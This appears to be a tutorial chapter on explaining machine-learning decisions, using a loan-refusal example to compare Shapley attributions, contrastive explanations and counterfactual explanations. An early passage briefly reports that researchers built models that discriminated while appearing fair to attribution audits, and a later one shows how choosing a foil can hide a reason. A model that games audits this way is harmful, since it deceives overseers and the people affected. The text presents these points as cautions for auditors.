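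Some researchers find it paradoxical to credit an input that the model does not use. Others want such credit because it can reveal that the model relies on a proxy, such as an address that stands in for race. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Conditional draws require a model of how all the inputs depend on each other, while independent draws create impossible cases, as shuffling does. Slack and colleagues exploited these impossible cases by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved fairly on the artificial cases, so the attributions did not reveal the discrimination.

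Conditional attributions also depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose the lender stores utilisation twice. Whenever missed payments change second or last, at least one copy has already revealed utilisation. Kumar and colleagues' formula then gives missed payments −36.7 instead of −35 and each copy −11.7, so the copies total −23.3 instead of −25, even though no score has changed. Frye and colleagues propose using only orders in which causes come before their effects. A redundant effect then gets zero attribution, but the analyst has to know which inputs cause which.

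Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional draws, but Kernel SHAP approximates them with independent ones. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) report in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that the independent version has since become dominant and that the most widely used software packages compute it. Its defenders argue that it measures the causal effect on the model's output of setting an input to a given value. That makes it the better choice for auditing the bank's model.

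### Score, probability or decision

The lender can explain the score, the probability of repayment it implies, or the decision. Suppose the odds of repayment are even at a score of 580 and double with every additional 20 points. The same Shapley calculation gives a different division among the inputs for each of the three.

| | Score | Probability of repayment | Approval (1) or refusal (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
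| Reference applicant | 650 | 91.9% | 1 |
| Income | −10 | −5.7 | 0 |
| Utilisation | −25 | −15.3 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | −35 | −20.9 | −0.5 |
| Refused applicant | 580 | 50.0% | 0 |

The shares for the probability are close to those for the score, but the effect of income now depends on the other inputs. Lowering income from 50 to 40 reduces the probability by 3.0 percentage points for the reference applicant and by 8.6 points for someone with the other two problems.

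Dividing the decision instead of the score gives income no share, because changing income does not turn an approval into a refusal in any of the eight mixtures. It lowers the reference score only to 640, which is still enough for approval, and every other mixture is already below the threshold. A lender that uses attributions to choose the reasons in its refusal letters could therefore list income or omit it, depending on whether it explains the score or the decision.

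### Attributions and the effect of a change

Kumar and colleagues mainly object that a Shapley value doesn't show what would happen if the input changed. In their example, a model scores people as 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average score is 0, so for someone with an x of 1, who scores 2, x gets an attribution of +2. Any change in x would lower that person's score, because 2 is the maximum, but the positive attribution might lead them to conclude that a higher x would raise it.

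Kumar and colleagues also consider a model that multiplies its inputs. If the inputs are independent and average zero, each gets an equal share of the product. A person with values of 100 and 1 scores 100, and each input gets 50. Symmetry requires this even split because neither input affects the average output until the other is known. But the split doesn't help someone who wants to know which input to change. They conclude that explanation methods should start from specific uses.

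Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a formal version of this objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-input functions, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values meet both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a straight path from the reference to the case and also gives −10, −25 and −35 for the loan.

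Suppose a model uses only utilisation and gives 650 at the reference value of 30 and 600 at the applicant's value of 50. Every complete method must attribute −50 to utilisation, whether the score near 50 is falling, flat or rising. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution and any behaviour near the case, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with both. If a rule for reading attributions is guaranteed to detect some behaviour at least 80 percent of the time, it also gives a false alarm at least 80 percent of the time for some model without that behaviour, which is no better than random guessing.

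The theorem applies to flexible models, such as ordinary neural networks, but not to linear ones. It describes the worst case, so real models might be easier to interpret. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple slopes and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular data sets, but no method did well on images.

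A Shapley value close to zero does not imply that an input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took such values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

Their remedy is to run the model on changed inputs. For ten inputs and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs detect sensitivity to a 5 percent change more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes crediting groups of inputs instead, and proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, while attributions to groups can succeed.

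### Irrelevant inputs with large scores

Other critics start from logic. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call an input relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee that prediction. They constructed a decision tree with four yes-or-no inputs that outputs 1 only when the first input is 0 and exactly one of the others is 1. If all four inputs are 0, the output is 0. The values of the last three inputs are enough to guarantee that output, so the first input is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.172, larger in magnitude than the −0.120 each relevant input gets.

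Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a smaller example.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The average output is 0.75. In this case both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. The output is 1 whenever input 1 is 1, whatever the value of input 2. Fixing input 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while fixing it after input 2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These two effects cancel, so input 1 is credited with zero and input 2 with the whole 0.25 difference from the average.

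Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 62 percent of them, an irrelevant input got a larger score than a relevant one in at least one case. In 1.9 percent, an irrelevant input got the largest score of all. These two problems occurred in about 10 percent and 0.2 percent of individual cases. These figures are a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in lending, because most such functions look nothing like a trained model. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem arises with any number of yes-or-no inputs, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the result to models whose output can't jump.

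Shapley values can be defended on the grounds that the dummy condition requires zero credit only for an input that never changes the expected output. Input 2 changes it whenever input 1 is unknown, so its credit reflects something real about the model. The dispute is about what importance should mean. The critics have narrowed their claim, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws to the choice of v(S), not to Shapley's rule.

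The corrected scores keep the rule but set v(S) to 1 if the values in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the two-input example, input 1 then scores 1 and input 2 scores 0. In the decision tree, each of the three relevant inputs scores 1/3. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) also outlines a simple change to the SHAP software that removes some of the problems.

For the loan refusal, the corrected scores give income and utilisation 1/2 each and missed payments zero, even though missed payments caused the largest deduction. An income of 40 and a utilisation of 50 guarantee refusal, since even a clean record brings the applicant's score only to 620. No other pair of inputs guarantees it, because a high enough income or a low enough utilisation would lead to approval. The corrected scores show which facts were enough for a refusal, but they are a misleading account of how the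 lender calculated the applicant's score.

### Confidence intervals

The −25 for utilisation has no sampling error, because it comes from a fixed formula, a single reference applicant and all six orders. In practice, most attributions are estimates, and *φ-Table* (2025) points out that they can vary with the random draws, the reference sample and the fitted model. As with permutation importance, repeating the calculation shows only the variation from the random draws.

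Analysts often average the absolute SHAP values over many cases to get an importance score. This average is biased because a useless input's estimated attributions still scatter around zero, and their absolute values can't cancel. Whitehouse and colleagues show that the usual estimate has a valid confidence interval only if the model's error shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. Flexible models can't achieve this, so the researchers add terms that correct for the errors in the model and in the attributions. The absolute value's kink at zero causes another difficulty, so they replace it with a smooth curve that becomes sharper as n grows.

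Their intervals describe the best possible predictor, so they don't suit an audit of the bank's current model. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) provides intervals for importance scores based on conditional draws. According to the paper, two existing packages for such scores, shapr and xplainfi, don't offer intervals with established guarantees.

*φ-Table* takes a simpler approach. It selects inputs by their SHAP values, fits a linear regression to the model's outputs, and reports standard errors and p-values for the regression coefficients, not for the SHAP values. These don't account for the selection step, so a small p-value may partly reflect that the analyst picked the inputs that looked strongest.

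### Reading a bar chart of attributions

Suppose a manager sees a chart for the refused applicant with bars of −10 for income, −25 for utilisation and −35 for missed payments. The manager can conclude that the applicant scored 70 points below the stated reference, and that half of this gap is attributed to missed payments when the interaction is split evenly. A nonzero bar also proves that the model uses that input if the software used independent draws and the calculation is exact, but not if it used conditional draws.

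A clean record would have added 40 points, not the 35 the manager might infer, and the lender would still have refused the loan at a score of 620. The short bar for income doesn't mean that the model gives income little weight. Each thousand of income adds a full point, and an applicant with an income of 10 would have had a bar of −40. Even a bar of zero for a protected characteristic wouldn't rule out discrimination, because the applicant's value may match the reference, or another input may act as a proxy.

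Two charts are comparable only if they use the same reference, the same kind of draws and the same output. Each chart should be labeled with all three, along with the number of samples if the values are estimates. If the manager wants to know what would have happened with a different input, the analyst should change that input and run the model again.

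## Explaining why one outcome was chosen over another

The attributions so far compare the refused applicant with a reference applicant who scored 650. The analyst chose that reference, and the applicant may never have thought of such a person. A contrastive explanation instead starts from the alternative the questioner has in mind (the foil) and gives only the differences between that and what happened (the fact).

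### Causes that make a difference

Hilton (1991) argues in *A conversational model of causal explanation* that every why-question has an unspoken "rather than". Suppose John laughs at a comedian. If nobody else laughed, the explanation is something about John. If John laughs at no other comedian, it is something about this one. If he has seen the comedian before without laughing, it is something about tonight. "Why did John laugh?" can imply any of these comparisons, and whatever the two cases share becomes background.

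An answer can be true but address the wrong question. *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) retells the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist wanted to know why he was a robber at all.

In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton, in a paper also called *Contrastive Explanation*, proposed a rule for choosing among causes, the difference condition. To explain why one thing (the fact) happened rather than another (the foil), we must cite a cause of the fact with no counterpart in the case of the foil. His paper *Making a Difference* applies the idea to a famine in India. A drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but not why it struck India rather than other countries that had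 the same drought. The government's failure to store food, another cause of the famine, might explain that.

The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a slightly different rule, that an explanation should give a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil if the foil had occurred. In his example, he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. Lipton objects that this explanation would satisfy the rule even if Oxford had invited him too, in which case the Monash invitation would not explain the choice.

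Lending has the same problem. Suppose two applicants each missed a payment and the lender refuses only one of them. The refused applicant's missed payment could not have caused the other person's refusal, so Lewis's rule would let the lender cite it, but Lipton's rule would not, because the other applicant also missed a payment.

### Why a contrast shortens the answer

Miller uses an invented program that identifies small animals from five features.

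| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

A full explanation of why the program calls an image a bee needs all five features. The answer to "Why a bee rather than a fly?" needs only the stinger and the wings. If the foil is a beetle, the answer also needs the number of eyes, and if the foil is a spider, it needs all five features. A contrastive explanation is therefore shortest when the foil is similar to the fact.

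Another philosopher, Dennis Temple, argued that "why P rather than Q?" simply means "why P and not Q?", so contrastive questions aren't a special kind of question. Lipton replied that "why P and not Q?" requires a complete explanation of both P and not-Q, which the questioner doesn't want. The animal example supports Lipton, because someone who can see only the wings can't fully explain why the image shows a bee, but can correctly explain why it shows a bee rather than a fly.

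A contrast can also be more useful than a complete list of causes. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. Many causes of the smoke also make the car run normally, so removing one might disable the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally leads the owner to the fault.

Miller turns the difference condition into a formal definition. It uses a structural model, which is a set of equations that determine each variable from others. The lender's formula is a simple one. A contrastive cause pairs the actual values of some inputs with alternative values, under these conditions:

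- The actual values are part of a cause of the fact.
- The foil did not occur.
- The alternative values would be part of a cause of the foil in some situation that the model allows.
- The two sides have no value in common.
- The pair includes as many inputs as the other conditions permit.

A cause here is a minimal set of values whose change would have prevented the fact. When the foil is approval, the refused applicant's missed payment is not part of any cause, because removing it would have been neither sufficient nor necessary for approval. The corrected Shapley scores also left it out.

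The third condition also covers foils that could never have happened. If a customer asks why the interest rate wasn't zero, but the lender's model never gives that rate, there are no two cases to compare, so the right answer is that the model can't produce a zero rate.

### Comparing two real applicants

The question "Why was I refused rather than approved?" compares a real decision with an imaginary foil, while "Why was I refused when my colleague got the loan?" compares two real decisions. Miller calls the second question bi-factual and the colleague's approval a surrogate.

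Suppose the colleague has an income of 50, a utilisation of 15 and one missed payment. The formula gives 650 + 15 − 30 + 7.5 = 642.5, above the threshold of 640. The interaction adds points because the colleague's utilisation is below 30. To explain the gap, the analyst takes the colleague as the reference, changes one input at a time to the applicant's value, and records the effect on the score.

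| | Colleague | Refused applicant | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Utilisation | 15 | 50 | −52.5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 642.5 | 580 | −62.5 |

Utilisation accounts for 84 percent of the gap. When the reference applicant had a clean record, missed payments were the leading reason, at −35 points. Now they contribute nothing because both applicants have one missed payment. The order of the changes doesn't matter in this comparison, since utilisation interacts only with missed payments, which don't change.

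The shared missed payment matters even though its own effect is zero, because it interacts with utilisation. If neither person had missed a payment, the same difference in utilisation would have lowered the score by only 35 points. An analyst should mention a shared input if it changes the effect of the leading reason this much.

Lipton argues that an applicant who asks about a colleague really wants to know what would have been different about themselves if they had got the loan. That question is vague, because there are many ways to get a loan. Naming a colleague makes it more specific by holding fixed everything the two people share, even similarities the applicant doesn't know about. Miller cites a study in which some clinicians using an AI diagnosis system in intensive care wanted the same kind of comparison, with past patients who had similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

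A contrastive explanation can also compare decisions about the same person at different times. If the applicant asks "Why did you refuse me when you gave me a loan last year?", the reason may be that the model has changed. Suppose the applicant's inputs are the same as last year, but the lender has raised its threshold from 570 to 640. Every input then has an effect of zero on the difference between the two decisions, and the higher threshold explains all of it.

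### Three possible outcomes

Suppose another lender's model can approve an application, refer it to a human underwriter or decline it. The model gives points to each outcome and chooses the one with the most. For an applicant with a missed payment and high utilisation, the points are as follows.

| | Approve | Refer | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Missed payment | −2 | +3 | +3 |
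| High utilisation | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The model declines the application. To explain this against a particular foil, the analyst subtracts the foil's points from the points for declining.

| | Decline rather than approve | Decline rather than refer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | −4 | −1 |
| Missed payment | +5 | 0 |
| High utilisation | +3 | +2 |
| Total | +4 | +1 |

The missed payment is the main reason for declining rather than approving. It doesn't affect the choice between declining and referring, because it adds 3 points to both scores. An ordinary attribution for the "decline" score would still rank it first, with +3. Subtracting attributions also works for Shapley values in more complicated models, because their additivity means that subtracting one score's attributions from another's gives the attributions for the difference between the scores.

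Contrastive and counterfactual explanations also differ more clearly when there are three outcomes. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) describes counterfactual explanations as giving the past events that would have brought the foil about. With two outcomes, the two kinds are nearly the same, since any change that overturns a refusal leads to approval. In the three-outcome model, removing the missed payment leads to approval, with 3 points against 1 and 2 for the other outcomes, but lowering the utilisation leads only to a referral, with 4 points against 2 and 3. A search for any change that alters the outcome could therefore mislead a customer who wanted approval by suggesting lower utilisation.

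Miller complains that most methods for answering "why not?" are counterfactual in this sense, because they find an altered case with the other outcome but don't point out the difference between fact and foil. Researchers don't all use these terms the same way, though. *Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026) uses "contrastive explanation" to mean a counterfactual explanation of why a model chose one category over another, and calls its own method "comparative".

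That method explains why a recommender system ranks one item above another. In its simplest version, it scores each item in the user's history between 0 and 1 for its contribution to the higher-ranked item, does the same for the lower-ranked item, and combines the two:

Comparative score = score for the higher item × (1 − score for the lower item)

Suppose a film in the user's history scores 0.9 for both the higher-ranked item and the lower-ranked one. Because it strongly supports both recommendations, its comparative score is only 0.09. Another film scores 0.6 for the higher item and 0.1 for the lower one, so its comparative score is 0.54. The explanation can be tested by running the system again without the selected films, which should make the two items swap places.

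### Weight of evidence

Attributions start from the inputs and measure how they move the output. The weight of evidence works in the other direction and measures how well each outcome predicts the inputs that the person actually has:

Weight of evidence for outcome A over outcome B = log [ P(inputs given A) / P(inputs given B) ]

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) adapted weight of evidence, an old statistical idea, to machine learning. Its explanations are contrastive because the formula needs two outcomes. For example, if a lender declines 20 percent of applicants and approves the rest, the two outcomes are being declined and being approved.

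| | Among declined | Among approved | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 60% | 15% | 4 | 1.39 |
| High utilisation, if there is a missed payment | 50% | 25% | 2 | 0.69 |
| Both | 30% | 3.75% | 8 | 2.08 |

The weights are natural logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. The lender approves four applicants for each one it declines, so the odds of being declined start at 1 to 4. The evidence multiplies these odds by 8, giving 2 to 1, or a probability of 67 percent. The explanation shows the starting odds separately from the evidence, which matters because people often neglect base rates. If missed payments were as common among referred applicants as among declined ones, at 60 percent, the weight of a missed payment for declining rather than referring would be log 1, or zero.

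The method needs the distribution of the inputs under each outcome. Few models compute this, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate it from the model's predictions, once for the whole model. A common shortcut treats the inputs as unrelated among cases with the same outcome. If missed payments and high utilisation tend to occur together, the shortcut counts some of the evidence twice.

The weights also depend on the order of the inputs, so starting with utilisation could divide the 2.08 differently. An input that the model ignores can get a large weight if it comes before a related input that the model uses. In the earlier example where a debt collector had called everyone with a missed payment, either the call or the missed payment would get all the evidence, depending on which came first. The weights therefore don't show which inputs the model uses.

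When there are many possible outcomes, the method rules them out in steps. A diagnosis might first favour viral diseases over bacterial ones and then flu over the other viral diseases, with separate evidence at each step. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested this with ten machine learning practitioners, using a model that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven of the ten struggled with the starting probabilities in the tutorial, but most correctly answered the questions that required the stepwise explanations. Two gave wrong answers because they confused negative weights with negative input values. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that these explanations work better than others.

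### Foil trees

A method from *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018) produces rules instead of scores:

1. Collect or generate cases around the one in question and run the model on them.
2. Train a small decision tree to separate the foil outcome from all others, giving nearby cases more weight.
3. Find the leaf, or end point, that contains the case. This is the fact-leaf.
4. Find a leaf where the tree predicts the foil, such as the one with the fewest decisions between it and the fact-leaf.
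5. Report how the rules that lead to the two leaves differ.

For loan applicants with an income of 40, a decision tree could split first on missed payments. The lender approves applicants with no missed payments if their utilisation is 30 or less, and those with one missed payment if it is 10 or less. The refused applicant's leaf has the rules "one missed payment" and "utilisation above 10". The nearest approval leaf differs only in the second rule, so the explanation for the refusal is that utilisation was above 10.

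A different tree could make the same predictions but first test whether utilisation is above 30. It refuses everyone above 30 and checks for missed payments only for the rest. The refused applicant is now two decisions from the approval leaf for people with a clean record and three from the one for people with a missed payment. The method picks the nearer leaf, so the explanation becomes that utilisation was above 30 and there was a missed payment. Both explanations are accurate, but only one includes the missed payment, because of how the training procedure ordered the tests. An analyst can check for this by training several trees and comparing the rules.

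### What is present and what is absent

Doctors justify a diagnosis partly by symptoms the patient doesn't have. For example, a patient with a cough and a fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu rather than pneumonia. Dhurandhar and colleagues applied this practice to neural networks in *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018). Their explanations use pertinent positives, which are factors whose presence is minimally sufficient to justify the classification, and pertinent negatives, which are factors whose absence is necessary for it.

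The neighbour from the opening section got the loan with a score of exactly 640. One missed payment would have lowered that score to 610, so the absence of missed payments was necessary for the approval, which makes it a pertinent negative. An attribution against a reference applicant who also had no missed payments would assign missed payments a value of zero, and so leave this reason out of the explanation.

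Pertinent positives are harder to define for numbers, because it isn't obvious what an absent income or utilisation would be. If "absent" means set to the reference value, the refused applicant's utilisation of 50 is enough by itself for a refusal, with a score of 630, and so is the missed payment, with a score of 620. If it means that the input can take any value, neither is enough, and only income and utilisation together guarantee refusal. The explanation should state which definition the analyst used.

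Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, give mathematical definitions and a two-phase algorithm for finding plausible pertinent positives. They work with specific kinds of model instead of treating the model as a black box, because they want to guarantee that the explanation is the best one.

Neither definition includes a foil. In the three-outcome model, a factor might count as necessary for declining because removing it would lead to a referral, even if the customer had asked why the outcome wasn't approval.

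### Finding the foil

The content of a contrastive explanation depends on the foil, yet people often leave the foil unstated, as *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) points out. The easiest solution is to ask. A branch employee can say "What did you expect to happen?", and a website can offer a short list of alternatives. A printed letter gives no chance to ask, so someone has to choose a foil in advance.

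One option for the comparison is the runner-up, the outcome with the second-highest score. It is easy to compute and suits a model builder who wants to know what nearly happened, but it can be the wrong comparison for a customer. In the three-outcome example, the runner-up is a referral, so the explanation would include only utilisation. A customer who expected approval would not learn about the missed payment, which was the larger reason.

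An explanation can also contrast what happened with its bare negation. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) does this for a program that schedules nurses. To explain why a nurse has a certain shift, the program considers schedules without that assignment and reports what would go wrong, such as an understaffed ward. This works when the rules attach penalties to bad results. Lipton would expect problems in other cases, because an event can fail to happen in many ways and a bare negation doesn't specify which one is meant.

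The analyst can also try to predict what the questioner expected. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people do this. They showed 200 participants in the United States 15 short scenes. In one, Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three possible foils the questioner meant. The other groups judged, for the same scenes, what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

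Judgments of what could have happened instead were the best predictor of the chosen foils, explaining 67 percent of the variation. Closeness explained 37 percent, and judgments of what could happen next explained 33 percent. The event seems to change people's expectations. In one version of the scene, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before the event, Frank is likely to act. Once Sally has opened the window, the natural question is why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

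This suggests that a lender should ask what a customer would consider possible after the refusal, rather than what the model would have forecast beforehand. However, the scenes were about everyday actions, and participants could choose only from foils the researchers had written. In conversation, people also signal the foil by emphasis. Someone who says "Why did you refuse *me*?" is asking for a comparison with other applicants, while someone who says "Why did you *refuse* me?" probably wants to know why they weren't approved or referred. Predicted foils can also shape the explanation itself, as when Buçinca and colleagues tested explanations that anticipated people's misconceptions.

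### Why a language model chose this word

At each step, a language model scores every possible next word or word fragment, so there are tens of thousands of possible foils. Contrastive attributions apply the subtraction from the three-outcome example to two of these scores. Suppose a model continues "Yesterday the keys" with "were". The table shows invented effects of two earlier words on the scores of three candidates.

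| Earlier word | "were" | "was" | "are" | "were" − "was" | "were" − "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | +2 | +2 | −1 | 0 | +3 |
| keys | +3 | −1 | +3 | +4 | 0 |

Suppose a language model is given a sentence containing "Yesterday" and "keys" and predicts "were". It predicts "were" rather than "was" because "keys" is plural, and "were" rather than "are" because of "Yesterday". An attribution for "were" alone would credit both words without separating the effect of grammatical number from that of tense. To compare two candidate words, the analyst should subtract their scores rather than their probabilities, because the probability of "were" also falls whenever a third word becomes more likely.

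Explaining a whole answer is harder because there is no fixed list of alternatives. The method in *CELL your Model* (2024) looks for a small change to the prompt that produces a contrasting response, for example one that contradicts the original. One of its two algorithms is short-sighted but effective for small prompts, while the other searches more carefully and limits how many times it queries the model. The result is close to a counterfactual explanation because it shows a change to the prompt that would have altered the response. The user can choose the kind of contrast but not the exact response used as the foil.

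Language models also answer people's why-questions, and they have to infer the foil to do so. Besch and Gerstenberg gave their 15 scenes to four models and compared each model's most frequent choice with that of the human participants.

| Model | Scenes where it matched people |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 |

Random guessing among three options would match in 5 of 15 scenes on average. The two better models matched far more often, but the models' judgments of what could have happened instead didn't reliably predict their own choice of foil. Newer models may be better at this. A firm that uses a chatbot to explain decisions can avoid the problem by having it state the foil, as in "You were declined rather than referred because…", so that the customer can correct it.

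### Whoever picks the foil picks the reason

The lender in the main example has approved the following four people, among others. Each row explains the refused applicant's score of 580 by comparison with one of them, splitting the interaction evenly as in a Shapley attribution.

| Approved applicant | Score | Income | Utilisation | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, utilisation 30, no missed payments | 640 | 0 | −25 | −35 |
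| Income 50, utilisation 15, one missed payment | 642.5 | −10 | −52.5 | 0 |
| Income 100, utilisation 50, one missed payment | 640 | −60 | 0 | 0 |
| Income 20, utilisation 10, no missed payments | 640 | +20 | −50 | −30 |

The leading reason is missed payments in the first row, utilisation in the second and fourth, and income in the third. In the fourth row, the refused applicant's income counts in their favour. Every number is correct, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal that someone had picked the foil to get a convenient reason. A lender could choose the first row to discourage complaints, since nobody can undo a missed payment, or the second to sell debt consolidation.

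A foil can also hide a reason completely, since any input with the same value for both people gets zero. If the lender always chose an approved applicant from the same postcode, a deduction for living there would never appear in an explanation. The same would happen with sex or age if the lender matched applicants on them. Choosing the most similar approved applicant tends to match people on these inputs, even though the rule sounds neutral.

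Letting the questioner choose the foil removes the lender's influence, but customers rarely know who else applied or what their files contain. The lender can instead fix a rule for choosing foils before it sees the case, publish the rule and name the foil in every explanation. An internal reviewer can compare a refused applicant with all the approved ones and count how often each input is the leading reason. If utilisation leads most often but the letter cites income, the lender should have to justify its choice of foil. To check whether postcode affects the decision, the reviewer needs a foil from a different postcode who is otherwise as similar as possible to the refused applicant. The reviewer may have to invent one and run the model on it.

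## Finding the changes that would have altered the outcome

A counterfactual explanation gives the refused applicant a change that would have led to approval, such as "You would have got the loan if your utilisation had been 10 percent." Finding one such change is usually easy, but there are often many, and some are impossible, useless or soon out of date.

### The search for the nearest approval

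Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for the closest altered case that has the desired output. Their search chooses the altered inputs x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual case, f the fitted model, y′ the target output and d a measure of distance. The search works much like training a model, except that it adjusts the inputs instead of the model's weights. Software that can train a model can therefore usually run the search too.

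The squared term penalises missing the target, the distance penalises straying from the actual case, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose the search may change only utilisation, and 25 percentage points count as one unit of distance. With a λ of 0.001, the search stops at a utilisation of about 19 and a score of 627, because going further would increase the distance by more than it would reduce the squared term's penalty. With a λ of 0.1, it reaches a score of 639.9. The analyst therefore raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. A score of 639.9 still means refusal, so the target should be slightly above the threshold.

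For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs of |change in the input| / spread of the input

The spread is the median absolute deviation. If the median utilisation is 35 and half of all applicants are within 25 points of it, the spread is 25. Dividing each change by the spread puts inputs with different units on one scale. Adding up absolute changes favours answers that change few inputs, which are easier to explain. Squaring the changes first favours answers that change more inputs, because moving one input by two units adds 4 to the total, while moving two inputs by one unit each adds 2.

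The search can get stuck at an answer that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so analysts run it from several random starting points and keep the result nearest the original input. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

### Four ways to reach 640

The refused applicant has an income of 40, a utilisation of 50 and one missed payment, and needs 60 more points. Each change in the table raises the score to exactly 640. The distances are based on a spread of 20 for income and 1 for missed payments.

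| Change | Distance, utilisation spread 25 | Distance, utilisation spread 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation 10 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Income 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| No missed payment and utilisation 30 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| No missed payment and income 60 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Removing the missed payment alone is not on the list because it would raise the score to only 620. The missed payment had the largest attribution, but an attribution doesn't measure how much further an input could raise the score. Missed payments can't go below zero, so 40 points is the most they can add. Utilisation can go well below the reference value of 30, and a utilisation of zero would add 75 points. Income took only ten points off the score, but it has no upper limit, so a large enough raise can make up for everything else.

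The nearest change depends on the spread of utilisation. With a spread of 25, lowering utilisation alone is nearest, at a distance of 1.6. With a spread of 16, having no missed payment and an income of 60 is nearest, at 2.0, compared with 2.5 for lowering utilisation alone. The applicant, the model and the threshold are the same in both columns, so a lender that recalculates its spreads from a new batch of applicants could change its advice without changing its model.

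Wachter and colleagues show that a poor choice of distance can produce unrealistic changes. They trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With unscaled squared distances, the search raised the grade average to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, because a grade point counted no more than an exam point. With the distance they recommend, the search kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

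Scaling each input by its spread in the data produces sensible numbers, but the spread doesn't measure how hard the input is to change. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that an extra year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. They argue that the scale should reflect the money, effort or time a change requires. But these differ between people, and the lender rarely knows them.

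### Ruling out impossible changes

With either spread, the search as written would choose minus half a missed payment over any of the four changes, because it also gives a score of 640 and has a distance of only 1.5. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem of impossible values with race, which their data recorded as 0 or 1 and their search set to values such as −0.3. They suggest limiting each input to its range in the training data. For an input with only a few permitted values, the analyst can fix each value in turn, search over the other inputs, and keep the nearest result.

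With race restricted to its two recorded values, the explanations for both Black students in the examples included changing their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. An explanation that leaves race alone doesn't show that the predictions are independent of race, because the search may have found a nearer change. Forbidding changes to race because nobody can act on them removes this evidence. It makes sense to run one search that lets inputs a person can't change vary, to audit the model, and another that holds them constant, to advise the applicant.

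Even when each value is permitted, the combination can be unrealistic. With images, tiny changes to many pixels can change which object a model identifies, although a person sees no difference. One solution is to use only real cases as counterfactuals. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the nearest training case with a different label. That label records the actual outcome, so the analyst should check that the model also predicts it. The paper also proposes giving no explanation when the training data includes too few cases like the one being explained.

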